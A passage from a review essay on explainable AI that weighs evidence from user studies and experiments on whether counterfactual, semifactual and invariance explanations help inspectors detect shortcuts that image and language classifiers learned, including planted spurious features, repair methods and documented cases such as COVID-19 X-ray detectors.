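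A counterfactual contains the same information in reverse. The student sees a picture that looks like a sneaker, remembers that the classifier gives it the opposite label from the original, and concludes that the classifier called the original a boot. This extra step could explain why counterfactuals helped less. In that case, the experiment measured how easily people could read the answer off the explanation, and provides little evidence about what they learned about the classifier.

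The advantage over counterfactuals is also statistically fragile. Its p-value was .042, in one of six comparisons between pairs of groups. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about .008, which this result would not meet. The advantage of alterfactuals over no explanation (p = .002) and the advantage of both kinds together over counterfactuals alone (p = .006) would still be significant.

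After making their predictions, the students rated the four features while they could still see all eight pictures, the classifier's answers and any explanations they had been given. Even so, those with explanations did not do reliably better than those without. This may be because most students already knew the answers, but the result gives no reason to think that students with explanations predicted better because they understood the classifier better.

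### Predicting after the explanation is gone

A better test would be to show people explanations, take them away and then ask about new cases. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) did this with 236 people and a model that estimates Dutch house prices. Participants saw no explanation, importance scores for each feature, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

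The version with ranges is partly an invariance explanation, because it shows a change that alters the model's output and how far the features can then vary without altering it again. For example, if the range is "a living area of between 90 and 100 square metres", the lower valuation would hold anywhere within it.

The experiment had three parts:

- For 20 houses, participants saw the details, the model's estimate and the explanation, and guessed the true price.
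- For another 20, they saw only the details, and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. They saw the answers and the explanation afterwards.
- For the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or to do it themselves.

In the first part, people who saw ranges made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. People who saw single-value counterfactuals (p = .079) or importance scores (p = .163) did not do reliably better than the group without explanations. But no two types of explanation differed reliably from each other, and single-value counterfactuals produced about three quarters of the improvement that ranges did. The experiment therefore does not show that ranges helped more than single values, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior.

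The second part is the better test of whether people understood the model. After 20 explained examples, people with explanations were not reliably better than people without them at guessing what the model would predict for a new house.

Röber and colleagues count the smaller errors in the first part as better understanding of the model, but people may instead have moved their guesses closer to the model's estimate, which was on the screen. Doing so would probably have reduced their errors, because in the last part people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model. The people who had seen ranges did trust the model more, as they chose it more often in the last part, at least when they could see all the details of the house.

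Whether people do better because they understand a model or because they follow it may not matter much when the model works well, but it matters a great deal when the model has learned the wrong goal. An explanation that mainly makes people follow the model will improve their guesses while the model is right and make them worse when the proxy it learned stops working.

### Which explanations people say they prefer

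Experiments on semifactuals have mostly asked people for their opinion. Kenny and Huang showed 15 Americans six loan applicants, three accepted and three refused, along with a semifactual and a counterfactual that a bank clerk could tell each applicant. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful each explanation would be, and decided for themselves what "useful" meant.

For accepted loans, semifactuals averaged 3.60 and counterfactuals 2.33. For refused loans, semifactuals averaged 2.6 and counterfactuals 4.53. Both differences were reliable, even though few people took part.

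The ratings make sense from a customer's point of view. After an acceptance, the customer can use the semifactual to get a larger loan or a longer repayment period, for example, while the counterfactual only describes how the bank might have refused. Customers who were refused learn from the counterfactual how to get the loan, and from the semifactual one more change that wouldn't work. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they showed only that people perceive semifactuals as useful.

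An inspector might rate the same explanations very differently. For example, a refused applicant could learn that the bank would still refuse him if he asked for less money and had more savings. This would discourage him, but an inspector would want to know why the bank refuses a smaller loan to someone with more savings. The low rating for semifactuals about refusals is therefore no evidence that they are bad at revealing faults.

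Aryal and Keane adapted this design to test whether people want to hear the reason behind a semifactual. They asked 15 people to choose the more useful of two explanations for each of 32 loan decisions. One explanation was the semifactual alone, and the other added the reason, a hidden feature such as a fair credit score. People chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% of the time for refused ones.

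These percentages count choices, not people. The reported p-values, all below .0001, are only possible if the tests counted each choice separately, which treats 15 people as a much larger sample. The preference may still be real, since it was strong for both kinds of decision. But no version of the explanation gave a false or irrelevant reason, so people may like any explanation that ends with a reason, whether or not the model used it. Because the method infers the hidden feature from a doubtful calculation, an inspector needs to know whether readers can tell a good reason from a bad one, which this experiment cannot show.

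In a second experiment, another 15 people chose between two bare semifactuals about the same feature. Aryal and Keane's method had classed one as bad and the other as good, because the good one changed the feature a lot and showed a strong seesaw pattern. People chose the good one 69% of the time for accepted loans and 81% of the time for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor is involved even when the explanation doesn't mention it. A simpler possibility is that they preferred the larger change. An accepted customer would rather hear about a much larger loan than a slightly larger one, regardless of the hidden features.

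Neither experiment included counterfactuals, and neither did the user study in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which compared different semifactuals about a game-playing agent.

### Liking an explanation is not the same as learning from it

People often don't prefer the explanations that teach them most, so their preferences aren't a useful substitute for testing what they learned. In the shoe experiment, satisfaction was almost the same for alterfactuals (3.65 out of 5), counterfactuals (3.54) and both together (3.58), although the groups' predictions differed. Röber and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people consistently reported that counterfactuals were useful and satisfying but performed better with them in only some experiments.

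Psychologists have tested how well people understand a fictional app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants rated explanations of 16 of its decisions, then predicted its decisions about 16 new people without any explanations. Some had seen counterfactual explanations, for example that a man would have been over the limit if his stomach had been empty. Others had seen causal explanations with the same content, for example that he was under the limit because his stomach was full. People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but both groups predicted the app's decisions equally well.

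People's prior knowledge affected their accuracy more than the wording did. They predicted 66% of the alcohol app's decisions correctly. When the experimenters relabelled the same numbers as facts about the safety of chemicals, which people knew nothing about, accuracy fell to 56%. Guessing would give 50%, so sixteen explained examples had taught them very little about the model.

When people imagined that the details were their own and decided whether they would drive, those who had read counterfactuals did agree with the app more often than those who had read causal explanations. But counterfactuals did better on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better on six. Agreeing with the app is also desirable only if the app is right.

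Nobody has run the same comparison with invariance explanations. The ratings collected by Kenny and Huang and by Aryal and Keane show what customers would like a bank to tell them, but they are very weak evidence about what an inspector would learn.

### Mistaking the model for the world

Even people who remember a counterfactual explanation perfectly may mistake its description of what a model would do for a description of how the world works. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested this with 93 people and a fictional AI that predicts salaries.

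Participants had to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. Of the nine features they considered, some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment, or have no obvious connection with salary, such as an office plant. One group was told nothing about an AI. The second was told that an AI had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third was also given a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated how well each feature predicts salary and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more.

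People who read the counterfactuals recommended these actions more strongly than either of the other groups. But their estimates of how well the features predict salary were not reliably higher than those of people who knew only the AI's prediction. So the counterfactuals changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, beyond any effect of knowing that the AI used those features. The effect did not appear for the degree or for working in the right sector, which people already recommended strongly.

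A model that predicts a higher salary for anyone with an office plant has probably learned a spurious correlation, which should worry an inspector. The counterfactual reveals this, but after seeing it, people became more willing to suggest buying a plant. Tešić and Hahn didn't ask whether the AI seemed faulty, so some participants may also have doubted it. Still, an explanation can expose a shortcut while making it look more reasonable.

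In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants read a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations describe those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. People who read both the note and counterfactuals recommended the actions no more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction, at least when they made their judgements within a few minutes of reading the note.

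Invariance explanations might cause the reverse mistake. Someone who reads "even if Tom had an advanced degree, the AI would still predict a low salary" may conclude that degrees don't affect salaries, when the problem is that the model ignores them. The runner experiment makes this plausible, because people saw the choice of painkiller as less of a cause once they knew the other drug would have made no difference. A similar note might help, but nobody has tested whether people make this mistake or whether a note would prevent it.

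### Nobody had to find a fault

Depending on the experiment, participants had to predict the model's answers, rate its features, guess a price, give advice or choose the explanation they liked best. None were asked whether the model had learned the wrong thing. Someone could do well at most of these tasks without noticing a fault, or notice one and have no way to report it.

Unlike an inspector, participants also didn't know what the developers intended. The forgery detector followed an arbitrary rule, and nobody told participants what a correct rule would look like, so learning that it ignored the year of creation gave them no reason to be alarmed or reassured. The shoe experiment came closer to an inspector's situation, since everyone knows what a boot is and the classifier got half of the pictures wrong. The students had to predict its mistakes, but nobody asked them to explain what the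 mistakes had in common.

A further experiment with the alcohol app gives a hint of what might happen in a real inspection. The psychologists reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations, so that drinking less, for example, put a person over the limit. People rated these explanations as much less helpful than the equivalent ones about chemicals, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. They then predicted the app's next decisions and got only 42% right, which is worse than guessing. For chemicals, where they had no knowledge to mislead them, they got 52% right. After 16 wrong decisions, people apparently still expected the app to give the sensible answer.

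A developer who has watched an agent run past a coin could make the same mistake, finding the explanation strange but still expecting the agent to fetch the next coin. Knowing what a model should do helps people recognise a wrong decision, but it can also stop them from expecting the model to make more like it.

In an experiment on fault-finding, researchers would tell participants the intended goal, give them either counterfactuals or invariance explanations, and ask whether the model had learned that goal and what it would do in a new situation. Some of the models would need to have no faults, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty.

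## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

With most models, nobody knows for certain what faults there are to find, so researchers can plant one to test whether explanations reveal it. They add a spurious feature to the training data, such as a tag in the corner of every picture of one class, and train a model on that data. Then they give explanations of the model to a person or a program and count how often that person or program finds the feature.

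A model may ignore a planted feature, so researchers have to check that it doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a *spurious score*. They took images that lacked the feature and that the model did not assign to the class linked to it, added the feature, and counted how often the model switched to that class. They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time whichever feature they added. The score is a counterfactual test ("if the X-ray had had a tag, the answer would have been different"). Anyone who suspects the right feature can run it, but the shortcut is harder to detect when nobody does.

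### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues trained models for three tasks: sorting X-rays of hands into five stages of development, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, always in a single class, such as hands from before puberty. They then tested three types of explanation:

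- *Feature attribution* highlights the pixels that affect the answer most.
- *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist or the tag, which the user defines with example pictures.
- *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

These explanations don't alter the input, so the study tested neither counterfactuals nor invariance explanations. It is still the best evidence on how much depends on the inspector's suspicions.

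Feature attribution worked fairly well when the inspector knew about the tag and looked at tagged X-rays of hands. On a similarity index that runs up to 1, the highlighted pixels scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal picture that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21. The methods also produced false positives. In models that ignored the tag, the highlighted pixels still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same picture.

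Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and normal models on untagged X-rays, to imitate an inspector who knows nothing about the tag. They concluded that the highlighted pixels do not reveal the fault. The highlights did differ between the two models, since three of the four attribution methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for similarity, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But an inspector rarely has a normal model to compare with, and the faulty model's highlights don't obviously look wrong on their own. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, but it too relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

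Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the inspector thought to test for them. If the inspector tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty model looked normal. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a program that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

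They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
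|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning none of the methods was effective. But even then, people who saw highlighted pixels or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating. The explanations may have made people who saw them uneasy without showing what was wrong.

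Whether people recommend a model is also a poor measure of whether they have detected its bias. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

An invariance explanation could still help an inspector who suspects nothing. The inspector would take an X-ray from before puberty, replace only the hand with a fully grown one, and check whether the model still classifies the image as "before puberty". The same test should work for the blurred background, which feature attribution missed. But it works only on images that contain the planted feature. The model had to use the bones to tell the other four stages apart, so the test would reveal no problem in X-rays from those stages. The inspector would therefore have to test every class.

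### Finding a planted bias in counterfactual images

Sixt and colleagues gave people counterfactuals and scored whether they found a planted bias. They invented two block-shaped animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Among animals whose legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the position of the legs, but was less useful for telling the animals apart. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

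The main experiment had 192 participants after exclusions. One group saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the model changed its answer. Another saw a plain grid of animals sorted by the model's answer and its certainty. A third saw concepts that a program had found. Everyone then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the model, with a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer.

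| Share of correct answers | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Block shape (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) | Posture (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 100% | 82% | 90% | 79% | 71% |
| Plain grid | 86% | 59% | 93% | 96% | 70% |
| Discovered concepts | 46% | 32% | 32% | 19% | 32% |

Counterfactuals raised the detection rate for the colour bias from 59% to 82%, but they also led more people to wrongly suspect the background. Both differences were reliable. Overall, the counterfactuals were not reliably better than the grid, which needs no explanation method.

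People suspected that the background affected the model's answer because it changed slightly in the counterfactual images, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour did. Twenty-one people said they noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Alterfactuals seem well suited to prevent this mistake, since they would change the background from red to blue and show the model giving the same answer.

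But the same approach could hide the real bias. Changing only the animal's colour reversed the model's answer in just 7% of cases, because colour mattered mainly when the legs were ambiguous. For the other 93%, "no matter what colour the animal is, the answer stays the same" would be true, and a reader who saw a few such examples would probably conclude that neither colour nor background mattered. (Changing the background reversed the answer in 3% of cases.) To reveal this kind of bias, an invariance explanation would have to show that the colour keeps the answer the same when the legs change, or the inspector would have to look for the few animals whose colour decides the answer.

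### Programs that find and remove shortcuts

Researchers now use image generators to produce counterfactuals of photographs and medical images. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of this kind on models with planted shortcuts. In the simplest test, the model was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square, but it learned to use the brightness of the background, which was correlated with the square's brightness in training.

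| Method | Attempts that changed the model's answer | Rate of exposing the background | Errors removed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| SCE (their own) | 100% | 103.9% | 93.4% |

The middle column comes closest to a detection rate. It is how often the background changed in the successful counterfactuals, divided by how often the background dominated the model's answer, so it can exceed 100%. The three older methods usually failed to produce a counterfactual, and when they succeeded, they mostly changed something other than the background. An inspector relying on them would have been unlikely to find the shortcut. Results were less clear for tissue samples in which cancer was correlated with a particular hospital. SCE changed the answer in only 53% of attempts on these samples and removed 22%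 of the errors.

These figures describe what the pictures contained. They did not depend on a person noticing anything, because a program that already knew the correct answers took the place of the user. Bender and colleagues argue that this is fairer than asking people, who may favour explanations that match their expectations. Using a program avoids that bias, but it cannot show how many users would notice a changed background and recognise it as a fault.

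The final column comes from a repair procedure called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, or CFKD. Bender's group describes it fully in a later paper, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Its title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. The procedure has four steps:

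1. A generator alters a picture until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, judges whether the intended feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual is "false": the model responded to something it should have ignored. The altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains again on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

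In one test, the model was supposed to recognise smiles, but a copyright tag was more visible on pictures of smiling people. At first the counterfactuals altered the tag, but after the repair they altered the facial expression.

The researchers measured success by averaging the model's accuracy over four groups of pictures: each of the two classes, with and without the spurious feature. A model that follows only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores about 50%.

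| | Square and background | Smile and copyright tag | Cancer and hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 51.1% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Strongest rival method | 78.6% | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

The researchers gave the rival methods an advantage by specifying exactly which pictures contained the spurious feature. CFKD's teacher needs to know only the intended feature, as does an inspector using an invariance explanation, so both methods can be used by someone who suspects no particular proxy. If CFKD's generator happens to change the proxy, the teacher can see that the model's answer changed even though the intended feature stayed the same.

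Most experiments used a program as the teacher. In a test on the squares, a human teacher also improved the model, while a teacher who accepted and rejected pictures at random reduced its accuracy to chance. So the improvement came from the teacher's judgement, not just from the extra pictures. But the human teacher answered only a narrow question about one pair of pictures at a time, and nobody measured whether the teacher could say afterwards what the shortcut was.

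CFKD also worked when the planted feature matched the class perfectly, because the generator could create the exceptions that the training data lacked. Large pretrained models still need such repairs. With a pretrained model for tissue images, accuracy on the cancer task rose from 70.6% to 75.2% after the repair.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods again, using little data and very strong spurious correlations, and found CFKD the most consistently effective. Both helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They also tested a program that groups heatmaps of highlighted pixels to find which pictures contain a shortcut. It struggled when features were complex and when very few pictures broke the correlation, the conditions where an inspector most needs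 help.

### What the image generator must be able to vary

A counterfactual image can reveal a shortcut only if the generator can change the shortcut. Many generators minimize the change in pixels, so they tend to alter small features rather than a whole background. SCE avoids this partly by searching on a smoothed copy of the model, whose output changes more gradually. Without the smoothing, only 2% of its attempts changed the model's answer. SCE also confines each change to a few features, and its rate of exposing the background fell from 103.9% to 25.8% without that restriction. A generator that can make the right changes can reveal shortcuts that highlighted pixels cannot, such as an object's size or the absence of a feature.

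The generator must also be able to change the shortcut separately from the intended feature. If the generator was trained on the same biased pictures as the model, it may have learned to associate smiles with tags, and so may remove both at once. The teacher would then accept the counterfactual as legitimate because the smile was gone. This is a danger in medicine, where *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that image generators meant to expose biases in data are also susceptible to spurious correlations.

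Invariance explanations depend on this separation just as much. Suppose a model relies on the tag, and an inspector uses a generator to remove only the smile. If the generator is biased and removes the tag too, the model correctly changes its answer from "smiling" to "serious", and the inspector wrongly concludes that it relies on the smile. Cutting and pasting by hand would avoid this, but the model might then respond to the visible edges.

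A model may use several shortcuts, so one counterfactual per picture is not enough. SCE prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones. For a model that recognised blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed how male or female the face looked, which revealed that the model also used gender. A program that generates invariance explanations could use the same idea to remove the intended feature in several ways.

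### Semifactuals as training data

Lu and colleagues use their semifactual film reviews to train models to rely less on shortcuts, and don't show the reviews to anyone as explanations. Annotators marked phrases of up to three words that gave the reasons for each label, and a language model replaced 5% of the remaining words. In a sentence that called a scene "sad", for example, "attempt" became "hint". A model trained on enough reviews in which the unmarked words vary but the label doesn't should learn to give those words less weight.

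The training set combined 50 reviews with 350 semifactuals. The table gives the model's average accuracy over ten runs on film reviews from the same source and on four other collections of texts.

| Training data | Same source | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50 reviews and 350 copies | 86.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
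| 50 reviews and 350 versions with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 50 reviews and 350 semifactuals | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |

The fairest comparison is with the versions in which any word could change, since these add just as much variety without using the annotators' marks. Semifactuals did better on all five tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the marks probably helped only a little.

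In a later stage, a program removed phrases from each review and measured how much the model's prediction changed. From the phrases with the largest effect, annotators picked out those that shouldn't have mattered, such as the title *Soylent Green*. Another program replaced these with alternatives such as "Gang Orange" to make new training examples. After this stage, words that nobody had marked as reasons accounted for 43% of the model's sensitivity, down from 57%.

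People in this study detected spurious features by reading a list of influential phrases, and the semifactuals came afterwards as the remedy. No one had planted the features, so there was no known answer against which to score the annotators. The study therefore supports using semifactuals to train models, but it does not show whether a reader who sees one would notice a shortcut.

These results also don't settle whether semifactuals are better than counterfactuals for training. With 100 reviews and 700 added examples, the method scored 80.3% on Twitter, compared with 70.0% for a model trained on 1,707 reviews and as many handwritten counterfactuals. But training on the 1,707 reviews alone produced only 71.2%, so the counterfactuals probably don't explain most of the gap. The method's clearer advantage is that it saves time, because marking a review took about three minutes and writing a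 counterfactual about five. Much larger language models can now classify reviews without any such training, so the method's value today is in tasks where models still learn from a few labelled examples.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have given one group semifactuals or alterfactuals and another group counterfactuals, and then measured who found a planted shortcut. Sixt and colleagues asked people to find a planted shortcut but did not test invariance explanations. Mertes and colleagues used both kinds of explanation, but without planting a shortcut. *DEXTER* (2025) planted a gender bias in a classifier, but its 100 participants rated written reports on how well they reflected the bias and did not have to find it themselves.

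An experiment to settle the matter could reuse the block-shaped animals. The researchers would train some models on data with a planted shortcut and others on clean data, use a spurious score to confirm which models use the shortcut, and tell every participant which feature the model is supposed to use. They would then randomly assign people to see a plain grid of the model's answers, counterfactuals, invariance explanations, or a mixture of the last two, with the same number of pictures in each group. Half of each group would get a list of suspicious features that includes the planted one, and the other half would get no warning. With the explanations hidden, each participant would judge whether one model had learned the intended rule, name the feature it used instead, if any, and predict its answers to new pictures where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. The main outcome would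 be the share of correct verdicts, with equal numbers of faulty and clean models. The researchers would need about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% between two groups. If people reason as the logic of unchanged decisions suggests they should, those who see invariance explanations without a warning should be better at recognising a faulty model, and those who see counterfactuals should be better at naming the shortcut.

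## Shortcuts found in trained classifiers and language models

Researchers have also found many shortcuts that nobody planted. These cases show what each kind of test can reveal, but not how often it succeeds, because there is no known list of the model's shortcuts to check the results against, and researchers rarely publish tests that find nothing. In some cases, researchers removed or replaced the information that should have decided the answer, and the answer stayed the same. In others, they altered something that should not have mattered, and the answer changed.

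### Image classifiers that need few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of a picture a classifier needs. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the model confident in its answer:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, τ is a threshold such as 0.99, and x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value. To find such a set, a program repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, until every pixel is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The resulting set guarantees less than Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reasons, because the masked pixels take one fixed value rather than every possible value.

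On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average to be 99% confident. Carter and colleagues then kept only the top-ranked 5% of pixels in each test picture and measured accuracy again.

| Network | Whole pictures | Top-ranked 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
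| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people who tried to classify such fragments got 19% right, compared with about 94% for people who see whole pictures.

So the networks can classify a picture without the object, but the fragments rarely show what they use instead, because the remaining pixels look meaningless to people. The results were more informative for a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It needed about 9% of a picture to be 90% confident, and the pixels sometimes suggested a proxy, such as bamboo for a giant panda or sky for a traffic light. Even then, the bamboo and the panda may each be enough to produce the answer. Distinguishing this overdetermination from a failure to use the panda at all would require showing the network a panda without bamboo.

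The pixels also differ between networks. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random initialization classified only 25.8% of the first network's fragments correctly. A shortcut of this kind found in one network may therefore not be present in another, even if the two have the same architecture.

### Questions reduced to a word or two

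Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did something similar with words. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, and stops before the answer changes. They used it on models that answer questions about a paragraph, answer questions about a picture, or decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

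On average, the shortened versions kept about two words of each question and one or two words of each second sentence. For example, the program cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. With the shortened versions, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the paragraphs and from 76 to 41 on the pictures.

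These results show that the model hardly needs the question, but they don't identify a proxy. The model must be relying on the paragraph rather than the word "did", but the method doesn't show which part of the paragraph.

Another of their examples uses a paragraph about where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl. The question asks where the Broncos practised, and the first word removed is "Broncos". The model still answers "Stanford University", although a reader could no longer tell which team the question is about. This single deletion is better evidence than the one-word questions because the shortened question still reads almost like an ordinary one.

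### Classifiers that never see half of the input

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the sentence-pair task should depend on both sentences. Researchers check whether it does by training a classifier on the second sentences alone, called a *partial-input baseline*. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that even a simple classifier of this kind performed well, and attributes this to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. They often added "not" to contradict the first sentence. When they needed a sentence that was merely compatible with the first, they often added a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family".

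In this case researchers did name the proxies, but they found them by studying the sentences. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out that the classifier's success alone would not have revealed them.

The classifier in this test also differs from the one people want to use, because it never sees the first sentence. Its success proves that the data contain a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences may not take it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly for models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. To test whether a judge relies on a cue, the researchers move the cue within the record of the attempt and leave the error where it was. If the verdict changes, only the cue can be responsible. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and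 Rudinger proposed in 2022 to use counterfactuals in a similar way on models that see both sentences.

A baseline that sees only part of the input can't detect a shortcut that depends on the whole input, so its failure doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by putting one of three code words in the first sentence of each example and one of three in the second. Of the nine possible pairs, three stand for each label, and every code word occurs with all three labels. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words without understanding either sentence, while a model that sees only one sentence does no better than chance.

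### Different pictures, same response

The images by Jacobsen and colleagues that looked like one object but got exactly the probabilities of another came from a network that can run backwards without losing information. Its output has two parts. One part, z_s, contains the scores that decide the class, and the other, z_n, contains everything that the classifier disregards. They took z_s from one picture and z_n from another, and ran the network F in reverse:

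x = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* studies an image classifier that can be run backwards to recover a picture from the network's output. That output consists of the class scores and the remaining values, called z_n. Combining the scores of one picture with the z_n of a second, then running the network backwards, produces a picture that looks like the second but has the scores of the first. A different technique revealed the same weakness in an ordinary network. The paper attributes it to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for learning more about a class once a few features predict it well. In one test, the training pictures of handwritten digits had an added pixel whose position identified the digit. The network made no errors in training, but its error rate was 57% on pictures without the pixel. A new objective that discourages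 the network from leaving information about the class in z_n reduced that rate to 35%.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a model as a natural picture or sound did. They called the result a *model metamer*. All later layers respond alike to the metamer and the original, so the model gives the same answer for both. People who sorted metamers from the last layers of ten vision networks into 16 categories did little better than chance. Many of the pictures looked like noise, and metamers of spoken words sounded like noise.

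Neither method identifies a proxy. A metamer contains whatever the network responds to, but in a form that nobody can read. Feather and colleagues also found that when people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks generally couldn't either. This suggests that those metamers reflect a peculiarity of the one network, because if they had preserved a regularity in the training data, such as bamboo next to pandas, other networks trained on the same pictures should have recognised it.

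The two lines of research found different effects of adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that it makes excessive invariance worse, whereas in Feather and colleagues' experiments it made metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. The results are compatible because they concern different inputs. The first concerns small changes to a real picture that give it a new correct label, and a network that has learned to disregard every small change will disregard these too. The second concerns pictures built from noise.

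### X-ray models that relied on markers and shoulders

The best-known shortcut exposed by a changed output was found in COVID-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using the same approach as several published systems. The 408 positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones. They did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

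That loss suggested a shortcut without identifying it, so the researchers looked for candidates with two kinds of explanation. Maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. They also highlighted the edges of the image. An image generator made negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks' outputs reliably changed for these images, but the generator had altered the lungs, letters and edges together, so the images couldn't show how much each feature contributed.

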